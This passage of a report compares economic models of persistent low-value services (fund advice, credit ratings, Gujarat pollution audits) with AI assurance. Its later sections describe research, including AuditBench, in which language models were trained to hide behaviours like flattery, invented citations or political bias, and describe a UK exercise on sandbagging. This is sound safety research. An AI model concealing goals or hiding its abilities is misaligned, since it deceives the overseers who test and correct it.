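| Average rank of funds bought, by the previous year's return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Annual turnover in ordinary, non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Alpha after all fees and rebates | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients, most of them slightly more often. They earned commissions on their own purchases, which made expensive funds a little cheaper for them. Even after counting those commissions, their own portfolios trailed a passive one by about 3% a year.

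Advisers who bought bad funds for themselves seem to have believed in them, rather than buying them to be able to tell clients "I own this myself". Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising and so had no clients left to persuade. These former advisers kept buying active funds with good recent returns, and the funds they chose were as expensive for their type as before. Advisers would also have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. If they had knowingly sold clients bad funds, their own picks should have done better than their clients'.

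So a poor service can persist because the people who provide it believe in it. A rule against conflicts of interest would not change their advice, because they already give clients the advice they follow themselves. Similarly, a red team could be scrupulously independent, use its favourite method on its own company's chatbot, and still miss most of the faults.

Incentives can still matter when advisers are sincere. According to the study, a firm that profits from expensive funds can hire people who sincerely like them. The two Canadian firms did little such screening, because their advisers were more like franchisees than employees. But market competition did not eliminate bad advice. Advisers who bought costly, poorly diversified funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than their peers, and clients who reported more financial knowledge paid higher fees than those who reported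 little.

The Canadian findings are strong evidence that advisers can give bad advice in good faith. But they come from two firms in one country, and some advisers in the sample may well have put commission first. The paper cites other studies showing that conflicts of interest also distort advice.

### Kahneman's bonus figures

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once showed advisers their own results at a firm that managed money for very wealthy clients. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes the spreadsheet he received, which covered about 25 advisers over eight years. The firm set bonuses largely by these results. Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and calculated how well the ranking in one year predicted the ranking in another. The average correlation across the 28 pairs of years was 0.01.

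Kahneman concluded that the firm was rewarding luck as if it were skill. The executives did not dispute the result when he presented it, and as far as he could tell they carried on as before. One of them told him afterwards, a little defensively, that he had done very well for the firm. Kahneman thinks people ignore statistics that clash with their own experience, and these advisers had spent years doing difficult work that felt like skill.

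Some of the firm's advisers may still have had skill. If they had differed as much in skill as the fund managers in the earlier example, the expected correlation would have been 1.25² / (1.25² + 5²), or about 0.06. With 25 advisers and 28 pairs of years, chance moves the average correlation by roughly 0.04 in either direction, so 0.01 is hard to distinguish from 0.06. Either correlation would be too weak a basis for bonuses, so the executives had good reason to change how they paid people.

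This case shows that a firm can hold data on its own performance for years without anyone doing a simple calculation, and can then be told the result without acting on it. It is one man's recollection of one unnamed firm, so we can't infer from it how often companies ignore such evidence.

### Five decades of index funds

Vanguard, the fund company founded by John Bogle, launched the first index fund for ordinary investors in 1976, eight years after Jensen published his study of fund performance. The company hoped to raise $150 million for the fund but raised about $11 million.

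Index funds grew slowly for a long time. Around 2012, index mutual funds held 9% of American mutual-fund assets, according to industry figures that Linnainmaa and colleagues cite. That figure leaves out exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and mostly track an index. With those included, index funds held about a fifth of the money in American long-term funds in 2010 and about half at the end of 2023. They overtook active funds around then, by Morningstar's count, when each group held a little over $13 trillion.

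Index funds therefore took about 47 years to reach half the market, and more than half of that gain came in the last 13. Part of the gain occurred without clients changing their minds. New savers can start with index funds while older ones stay in active funds, and index funds hold a higher proportion of shares to bonds than active funds do, so they gained more from the long rise in share prices.

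### What moved the money

Investors could not move to index funds until the funds existed, but having a cheap substitute available was not enough to move their money. More than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund companies offered a passive fund around 2012, yet index funds had only 1.5% of the Canadian market, compared with 9% in the United States.

Advisers are probably part of the reason, because they strongly influence what clients buy. The best evidence comes from Canadian clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Most of these clients were moved as a group to a new adviser at the same firm, so they had not picked someone who shared their tastes. Before the switch, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser. Afterwards, the overlap was more than four times as high, close to what it had been with the old adviser. This is causal evidence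 that advisers shape portfolios, but it does not measure how much they delayed the shift to index funds.

Publishing performance figures probably helped move money to index funds, but more slowly than one might expect. Index funds grew both before and after S&P's scorecards began, so timing alone is weak evidence of the scorecards' effect. Buyers did respond to performance data. Jenkinson and colleagues found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past returns brought a fund 18% more assets. But this response only moves money between active managers. To leave active management altogether, a client has to ask whether any active manager is worth hiring.

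Clearer information about fees has a similar limit. In an experiment published in 2010, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian asked people to divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the S&P 500, and paid them according to the result. The funds held practically the same shares, so the sensible choice was the cheapest. Showing people the fees reduced what they paid, but most still did not choose the cheapest fund. Many were influenced instead by the funds' returns since launch, which differed mainly because the funds had started at different times. These results give a reason to doubt that disclosure alone moved trillions of dollars to index funds.

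Britain banned commissions on new investment advice from the start of 2013. This removed an obstacle to recommending index funds, whose low fees leave little to pay an adviser. But index funds were also growing quickly in the United States, which had no such ban, so their growth in Britain after 2013 does not show what the ban achieved. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare British investors who used advisers with similar investors who did not, before and after the ban. The Canadian findings suggest that the effect would be smaller than reformers hoped, since advisers who believe in active funds can keep recommending them without commission. A ban might still work over a longer period by changing who wants to be an adviser.

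American employers faced pressure from lawsuits. In *Tibble v. Edison*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015, employees complained that their retirement plan held the retail versions of several funds when cheaper institutional versions of the same funds were available. The court ruled that those in charge of a plan must keep monitoring its investments after choosing them. The ruling did not require anyone to prefer index funds, but fear of similar suits may have pushed employers towards low fees, and index funds are an easy way to get them. Money had been moving to index funds for years before the ruling, so the case cannot have started the shift.

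Of these explanations, default investments have the clearest causal support. In 2001, Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Many more people joined, and a large share of them kept both the contribution rate and the fund that the company had chosen for them. The fund was a money-market fund, a very cautious investment that few employees had picked for themselves. A default can therefore move savers into funds they would not otherwise choose, including poor ones.

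After a 2006 law encouraged automatic enrolment, many American employers made target-date funds the default investment in their retirement plans. These funds shift from shares to bonds as a worker nears retirement. Some are built from index funds and others from active ones. Where employers chose the index-based kind, money moved into index funds without any saver having to read a scorecard or compare fees.

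Active managers lost market share but kept plenty of customers. Assets in American active funds grew from roughly $8 trillion in 2010 to about $13 trillion at the end of 2023, because market gains exceeded the money clients withdrew.

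## Economic models of services that survive without proof

Most buyers of active funds stayed despite having decades of published returns to consult. Economists and sociologists have proposed several explanations of how a service can keep its customers without showing that it works. These explanations differ on what buyers know and what they are really paying for, and therefore imply different remedies.

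### Credence goods

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, coined the term *credence good* for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is an example. If the engine runs again after a $500 repair, the owner still doesn't know whether a $200 repair would have fixed it. By contrast, a shopper can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it, to use the examples in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

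A dishonest garage can do too little work, do more than the car needs, or do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) calls these undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging, and cites evidence that they are common. In one Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier, but American research found that the rate of caesarean births changes with how much extra insurers pay for them.

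A garage's customers can sometimes protect themselves without understanding engines. Suppose a minor repair costs the garage $100 and a major one costs $400, and the customer can check which one the garage did by asking for the old parts. If the garage charges $150 and $600, it earns $50 on a minor repair and $200 on a major one, so it has a reason to recommend the major one. If it charges $200 and $500, it earns $100 either way and has no reason to lie about which one the car needs. Customers who understand this will avoid garages that earn more on one repair than the other, which gives garages a reason to set prices that earn the same on both. If customers cannot check the work but can make the garage pay when the car still fails, a flat price for any repair has the same effect, because the garage will choose the cheapest repair that works.

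Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition keeps experts honest in this way if three conditions hold. The work must be checkable or the expert liable for failure, customers must be alike, and a second diagnosis elsewhere must cost enough that customers stay with the expert who made the first one.

AI assurance meets these conditions poorly. The assurer often helps decide how much testing a model needs and then sells the testing. A developer could prevent overcharging by checking logs to confirm that the assurer ran the tests on the bill, but could not tell from the logs whether the model needed different tests. Liability is even weaker, because a developer may wait years to learn that a red team missed a dangerous weakness, whereas a driver knows at once if the car won't start. Undertreatment is probably the greatest danger, since a developer in a hurry to launch will not complain that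 the testing was too short.

A buyer who knows nothing about quality can refuse to buy, so ignorance alone does not explain why such a service survives. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, models sellers who charge the same fixed price and choose how much to spend on quality. The buyer sees a noisy signal of each seller's quality and buys from the seller with the best signal, if it is good enough. More competitors make it riskier to cut quality, because a seller who does so is less likely to have the best signal. Adding sellers therefore raises quality or makes buyers more willing to buy if the signals are informative enough, but if they are too noisy, nobody buys, however many sellers there are.

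If a service sells well even though buyers have very poor information about its quality, there must therefore be some other source of demand. Buyers may want comfort, hold mistaken beliefs, be spending someone else's money, or value the report for what it lets them do.

### Trust and anxiety

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) models investors who are too nervous to buy shares on their own and would otherwise leave their savings in the bank. They hire a manager partly to feel safe enough to invest. Their trust in the manager comes from personal contact, advertising or a friend's recommendation, not from past performance.

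In the model, a client values an investment at

E(c) − (a/2) × Var(c),

where c is the client's final wealth, E(c) is its expected value and Var(c) is its variance, a measure of risk. The number a is the *anxiety parameter*. It measures how much a given amount of risk bothers the client, and it depends on who is managing the money. For a client investing alone, a is infinite, so the client takes no risk at all. With the manager the client trusts most, a is finite. With a rival manager it is higher, because the same shares feel more dangerous in a stranger's hands.

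Two managers compete by setting fees. Let R be the return that shares are expected to earn above a bank deposit, and let θ measure how unevenly clients trust the two managers, from 0 (equally) to 1 (very unevenly). Competition then leads both managers to charge

f = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2.

If R is 5% and θ is 0.5, the fee is about 0.83% a year. If clients trust both managers equally, θ is 0 and the fee falls to cost, which the model sets at zero. The anxiety parameter does not appear in the formula. A manager can charge only for the extra anxiety a client would feel with the rival, so even a very nervous client pays nothing extra if they trust both managers equally.

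Anxiety instead determines how much the client invests. The client puts a share (R − f)/(aV) of savings into shares, where V is the variance of their returns. If V is 0.04, the client invests about 52% of savings when a is 2 and about 26% when a is 4. When a is 2, the client earns more each year than the bank would have paid, by about 2.2% of total savings, but trails an index fund by 0.83% on the money invested. The client is therefore right to prefer the manager to the bank, even though researchers who compare the manager with an index fund correctly find a negative alpha.

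The model depends on the assumption that clients would not buy an index fund on their own. Many people now do, though others hold one only because an employer or adviser chose it. In support of the model, Gennaioli and colleagues cite a study of people whose age, income and similar traits made them likely to use an adviser. Those who used one held portfolios that moved considerably more with the market than the portfolios of those who didn't. Advice may have made them more willing to take risks, or they may have sought advice because they were already willing to. Two of the model's three authors co-founded a money management firm, which gives them some interest in a favorable explanation of its fees.

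In the model, both the fee and the amount invested rise with the return clients expect, whether or not that expectation is correct. If clients come to expect twice the return from technology shares, the manager's profit from selling them a technology fund quadruples. A manager who knows the shares are overpriced therefore earns more by going along with the mistake than by correcting it.

A nervous hospital might similarly adopt a chatbot only because a trusted firm has tested it. The model implies that this firm could charge more than an unknown rival for equally good testing, and that assurers will concentrate on the dangers clients already worry about. Persuading a nervous saver to buy shares usually helps the saver, because shares have usually paid more than bank deposits over long periods. But persuading a client to adopt an AI system may not help the client. If the chatbot gives bad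 medical advice, the hospital had good reason to be nervous, and the assurer's reassurance did harm.

### Skill that new money uses up

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) gives the most favourable account of active management. In its model, clients are rational and many managers are skilled, but clients earn no more than they would in an index fund.

The model has three main assumptions. Managers differ in skill, and everyone, including the managers, learns about their skill from past returns. Running a larger fund costs more per dollar invested, because big trades move prices and good ideas run out. Investors move money freely into any fund they expect to beat the index after fees, and out of any they expect to lag it.

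Suppose a fund manager can beat the index by 5% on the first dollar, loses 0.02 percentage points of that advantage for every $1 million in the fund, and charges a 1% annual fee. With $100 million, the fund beats the index by 5 − 2 − 1 = 2% after fees. Investors notice and add money. At $200 million, the advantage is 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, and they stop. The manager now collects $2 million a year, and the clients get the same return as an index fund.

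If the fund then has a very good year, investors may raise their estimate of the manager's skill to 6%. They add money until the fund reaches $250 million, where the expected advantage is again zero. So the good year does not predict another, even though investors were right to respond to it. Berk and Green showed that the lack of repeat winners, which most economists had taken as a sign that success was luck, could also result from investors competing for skilled managers.

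They then chose values for skill that made the model roughly match how long real funds survive and how strongly investors respond to returns. With these values, about 80% of managers could beat their fees on the first dollar they managed. This figure depends on investors being rational. If people rush into funds after a lucky year, the model will wrongly count the inflow as evidence of skill.

Fama and French reject the model because it predicts that clients will match the index after costs, whereas clients actually fell about 1% a year short. They also object that it violates Sharpe's arithmetic, because it has investors in active funds beating the market before costs but does not specify who loses. If the losers were people who trade for themselves, active funds as a group should have beaten the market before expenses, but they only roughly matched it.

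Other evidence is mixed. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated that 75% of funds had a true alpha of zero after expenses, as the model predicts. It also found that skilled funds had almost disappeared by 2006, leaving few winners to offset the funds that lost money. *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds* (Berk and Tonks, 2007) found that funds with two bad years in a row tend to keep doing badly because their remaining investors do not leave, whereas the model depends on those investors leaving. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025) argued that the model also mishandles changes in a fund's size that come from its own investment returns.

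The model still explains well why skilled managers become rich and their clients do not, but not why clients accept lower returns than an index fund would pay.

A very good red team could follow the same path. As its reputation grew, it would take on more clients, give each of them less of its best testers' time, and raise its prices until developers gained little by hiring it. A skilled red team could therefore offer disappointing value for money, and a planted-fault test could reveal its skill. But developers have no monthly returns to guide them, so a red team's long client list is weaker evidence of skill than a fund's size.

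### Someone else to blame

The people who choose a service often spend their employer's money and consider their own jobs when choosing. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, studied company pension plans that promised workers a fixed pension. The company had to cover any shortfall if the plan's investments did badly, but the treasurer and staff who chose the investment managers would not personally pay for a poor choice.

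An index fund would have left these staff with little to do, threatening their budgets and jobs, and would have made them answerable for the result. If they hired an outside manager, they could fire that manager after a bad year, and a consultant could share the blame. They also spread money among managers with different styles, so that nobody could ask why they had missed the investments that had just risen. Managers competed for this business by offering frequent meetings and clear stories about their strategies, which helped the staff explain bad results to their superiors.

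Between 1983 and 1989, the average share fund in the study lagged the S&P 500 by 1.3% a year before fees. In a published comment, the economist Oliver Hart pointed out that if the managers had all followed similar strategies, their 769 funds provided only seven independent observations, one for each year. The study did not measure how much of the shortfall came from treasurers protecting themselves.

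According to Hart, shareholders would gain from stopping the waste, but they were scattered and each had little at stake. Senior managers might see little of the saving in their own pay, and the treasurer's staff could lose their jobs. He expected more pressure to invest well at companies whose pension plans were short of money, because those companies would have to make up the shortfall.

A similar calculation could lead managers to buy AI audits. Suppose a hospital's technology manager thinks a new chatbot has a 2% chance of causing a scandal. If it does, the manager has a 50% chance of being fired without an outside audit, but only a 10% chance with one. If losing the job would cost the manager $500,000, the audit is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $500,000 = $4,000 to the manager, even if it does nothing to prevent the scandal. The hospital pays for the audit, so the manager has good reason to ask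 for one at almost any price the hospital will accept. The manager also has little reason to ask how many faults the auditor usually finds, since hiring a famous auditor protects the manager better than hiring an obscure one that finds more faults.

### Shopping for a lenient assessor

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The company issuing the bond usually pays them, so this is an auditee-pays model. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the agencies gave their top rating to many complex bonds backed by mortgages. An analyst at one agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Many of the top-rated bonds later collapsed.

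Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model how this can happen. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency privately receives a usually accurate signal of which it is. The agency shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the agency's incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

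When a rating agency has a bad signal about an investment, an honest rating earns it nothing, because the issuer will not publish the rating. A generous rating might earn a $1 million fee but risk $20 million of future business if the investment defaults. If the chance of default is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom the chance might fall to 3%, cutting the expected loss to $600,000 and making the generous rating profitable. Booms may also bring in more trusting investors, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer.

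Issuers can get inflated ratings even from honest agencies by asking several and publishing only the good ratings. Suppose each agency mistakenly approves 20% of bad investments, and their mistakes are independent. A bad investment then has a 20% chance of getting a good rating from one agency, a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of getting at least one from two agencies, and a 49% chance with three. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies can therefore serve investors worse than one, even though two ratings contain more information. Competition helps in Wolitzky's model because the buyer who picks the seller wants quality, whereas an issuer picking an agency wants a high rating.

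The evidence they review fits the model. Corporate bond ratings deteriorated as the agency Fitch became a stronger competitor. Ratings of mortgage-backed bonds were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and agencies rated the complex products of large issuers more favourably. These are correlations, and honest error also contributed. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate how severe the losses could be. Changing who pays for ratings would not have corrected those assumptions.

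Bolton and colleagues recommend a combination of reforms because each leaves a problem unsolved. If issuers pay in advance whatever the result, agencies no longer gain by inflating a rating, but issuers can still collect several ratings and publish the best. Requiring every rating to be published prevents this. An agency that is paid regardless of the result may still stop spending money on accurate methods, so someone also has to oversee the methods.

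AI developers are in a good position to shop for lenient assessors. Their contracts are confidential, so outsiders might never know if they dropped an assurer for reporting bad findings. An assurer's reputation is also less at risk than a rating agency's. A bond default is public and has a date, whereas an AI failure may be rare, secret or hard to trace to something the assurer missed. And because there are only a few frontier developers, losing one as a client could ruin an assurer.

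To limit shopping for lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms for audit contracts, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between developers and auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. A field trial in Gujarat, India, tested similar changes on pollution auditors.

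#### When a developer would choose the strict auditor

Suppose a safety certificate that customers fully trust would bring a developer $10 million in extra business. A strict auditor passes 70% of applicants, and a lenient one passes them all. The developer does not know whether it would pass, so it puts its chance with the strict auditor at 70%. The strict auditor then offers an expected 0.7 × $10 million = $7 million. If customers discount the lenient certificate by a fraction d, it is worth $10 million × (1 − d). When the two auditors charge the same fee, the developer will choose the strict one only if

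10 × (1 − d) < 7, or d > 30%.

A developer that is 95% sure of passing a strict audit will choose the strict auditor if customers discount the lenient auditor's certificate by just over 5%, while one that gives itself a 40% chance will do so only if the discount exceeds 60%. At a discount of 30%, the more confident developers will go to the strict auditor and the doubtful ones to the lenient auditor. Customers who notice this should discount the lenient certificate even more, which would push more developers towards the strict auditor. This is the best theoretical case that customers could discipline AI assurance without regulators.

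The process depends on customers knowing which auditor is strict. A developer that can hide a failure does better by trying the strict auditor first and going to the lenient one if it fails. With a discount of 20%, this plan is worth 0.7 × $10 million + 0.3 × $8 million = $9.4 million, compared with $8 million from going straight to the lenient auditor. The developer has a 30% chance of paying a second fee, but the plan is still better unless that fee exceeds about $4.7 million. The strict auditor gets plenty of work, and every developer ends up with a certificate.

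Customers also need a reason to apply the discount. An investor who picks a bad fund loses money and can leave. But if criminals use a chatbot to break into a hospital's records, much of the harm falls on patients, who rarely had any say in who tested the chatbot. The developer's customers may care about the certificate only because it satisfies their own insurers or lawyers. The discount can then be close to zero even when the people at risk would want a very large one.

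### Adoption for legitimacy

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why a certificate might be worth $10 million to an organisation even if it is weak evidence of safety. Their article *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that schools, hospitals and firms depend on the approval of outsiders who cannot easily judge their work. These outsiders look instead for features they expect a proper organisation to have, such as qualified staff, a planning department or an evaluation programme. An organisation that adopts these features finds it easier to get money, customers and official permission, whether or not the features improve its work.

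The features an organisation is expected to have may get in the way of its work. Meyer and Rowan say that organisations deal with this by *decoupling*, keeping the formal structure for outsiders while staff carry on much as before. Organisations also tend to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on everyone's good faith. For example, an AI developer might set up a safety committee, commission an annual audit of the committee's minutes, and leave the engineers to decide when a model is ready.

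A company may buy an audit because its leaders want legitimacy or because an employee wants to avoid blame. The employee fears losing their job, whereas leaders who want legitimacy may be secure in theirs and sincerely believe that responsible companies get audited.

The theory predicts that organisations will increasingly adopt a practice because others expect it, rather than because it suits their needs. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker tested this in 1983 on American cities that adopted civil-service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where state law did not require the rules, a city's characteristics helped predict early adoption but became less useful for predicting adoption over time. This fits the theory, although later cities might also have copied the rules because they had seen them work.

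Michael Power, a professor of accounting, applied similar ideas to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997), using mainly British examples. He argued that when work is complicated, auditors often check the organisation's own system for controlling the work rather than the work itself. In a hospital, they may confirm that doctors meet regularly to review mistakes, which is much easier than finding out whether patients get better care. Staff then put effort into producing the records that auditors want. When an audited organisation fails, the public usually demands more or better audits, which can help the auditing industry grow.

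Power's account is difficult to test if both success and failure lead to more auditing. One test would be to show an organisation that its auditor misses most planted faults and see whether it renews the contract. The theory also allows for real benefits, since a company may hire safety staff for appearances and find that they take the job seriously, win arguments and delay a dangerous release. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing of AI, warn that it could become a "checkbox exercise".

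### What would end persistence

These explanations can all apply to the same audit. A company's nervous board may want reassurance, its safety manager may want protection from blame, and its customers may want a certificate for their files. A reform that addresses one of these motives can leave the others in place.

| Model | Why buyers keep paying | What would end persistence | What that would mean for AI assurance |
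|---|---|---|---|
| Credence goods | They cannot tell what they needed, even afterwards | Checkable work or liability for failure, with prices that make honesty pay | Planted-fault tests; assurers who pay when they miss detectable faults |
| Trust and anxiety | A trusted provider makes risk feel bearable | Equal trust in rival providers, which drives fees down to cost, or buyers confident enough to act alone | Comparable public records for every assurer; developers or customers able to run good tests themselves |
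| Skill that new money uses up | Some providers are skilled, and clients pay for the full value of that skill | Clients who learn that a provider's skill does not cover its fee, and leave | Results for each assurer, compared with what the developer's own staff find for the same money |
| Blame avoidance | The service protects the person who chooses it | Employers who judge that person on results, or a chooser who bears the losses | Boards that ask for detection rates; insurers that choose the assurer and pay the claims |
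| Shopping for lenient assessors | The organisation under review chooses who checks it and hides bad results | Fees that do not depend on the result, publication of every result, and oversight of methods | Someone other than the developer assigns the assurer; a public register of every audit started |
| Adoption for legitimacy | Outsiders expect the practice and do not ask whether it works | Outsiders who withhold approval until they see evidence of results | Regulators and large customers who accept certificates only from assurers with demonstrated efficacy |

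## Experiments that measure how well auditors find faults

An auditor can fail by keeping quiet about a fault or by lacking the skill to find it. A field trial in India tested whether pollution auditors report honestly when someone other than the polluter chooses and pays them. Experiments on AI auditing have instead measured skill by hiding faults in models and counting how many the auditors find.

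### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor check them every year. Farmers had sued over waste dumped in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the later trial. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure air and water pollution. The auditor reported to the state regulator, which could fine or close plants that broke the limits.

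Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. These rules looked strict, but plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

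Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. A random half kept the ordinary system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes during 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
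- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

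Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put only 41% within it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats. If the plants had been aiming to pollute just under the limit, both sets of readings would have clustered there, so the auditors were evidently making numbers up.

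Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings at ordinary plants were within the limits, but auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of false reporting, but if auditors report honestly, mismatches should occur in both directions and roughly cancel out. The four changes together reduced the gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

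Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system than under the old one. They already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when they had a reason to.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the ordinary system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The exact size is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system strongly affect the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell by a third to a half.

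Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up but gave the others little reason to change. An honest audit of an AI developer might similarly achieve little if nobody penalises the developer for a bad result.

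### Which change made the difference?

The trial gives strong evidence that the package worked, but it cannot show which part mattered, because every plant in the new system got an assigned auditor, central payment and the chance of a repeat visit from the start. Testing every combination of the four changes would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and groups that small would not have given a reliable answer.

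The parts probably also depend on one another. If plants choose their auditors, they can pick lenient ones even when someone else pays. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take a bribe with little risk. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford the laboratory tests.

Auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of the bonuses' separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been drifting down, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, with no similar rise at plants outside it. The bonuses may have made auditors more candid, but this is a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised one. When the researchers introduced the bonuses, they also showed auditors their scores from the first year, so feedback alone might have had some effect.

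Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but 3ie reports that as of 2019 it had not introduced independent repeat measurements. The state was therefore using an untested version of the system, without the measurements that would have revealed whether auditors were still cheating.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar check for AI, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access as the first. Repeat readings worked well in Gujarat because two competent people using the same equipment should get roughly the same pollution figure. Two red teams can miss the same faults, so a repeat audit cannot replace a test on known faults.

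### Faults planted in AI models

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue and conceal the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This is encouraging, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a success rate.

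*AuditBench* provides a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted the behaviours using either sample conversations that demonstrated them or documents that described them, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, implanting method and secrecy training.

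The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: a second AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
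| User simulation: a second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: a second AI supplies the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Petri: the agent reads summaries of tests run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI to produce a wide variety of prompts. When the auditing agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often ignored them, and in two-thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, it never used it. Some tools did harm, such as honesty steering, which made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The list of tools an assurer has is therefore poor evidence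 of how many faults it finds.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but in only 22% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Text completion with a second AI reached 87% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. An assurer tested only on the easier models could therefore score very well and still miss most of the behaviours in the harder ones.

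Tools for examining a model's inner workings, which many people expect to help auditors find more, raised the agent's average success from 40% to 47% on the easier group but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger secrecy training. Better tools or a more capable agent might change this result. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so all of these success rates may understate what an AI auditor could find today.

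### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so the test cannot measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model without one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) gave an AI auditor samples of answers from 14 of the *AuditBench* models and from the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, without telling it which model had produced which samples.

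When the prompt pressed the models to name a goal, the auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 80% of trials with 20 answers. But when it was given 50 answers to the same kind of prompt from the clean model, it correctly concluded that nothing was hidden in only 8% of trials. With gentler prompts, it did so in about half. Most of the false alarms concerned a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which an experienced human might have dismissed. Even so, an 80% success rate means little if the auditor also finds something wrong with almost every clean model.

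Human auditors have raised false alarms too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute on *sandbagging*, when a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team could also give any of the five odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

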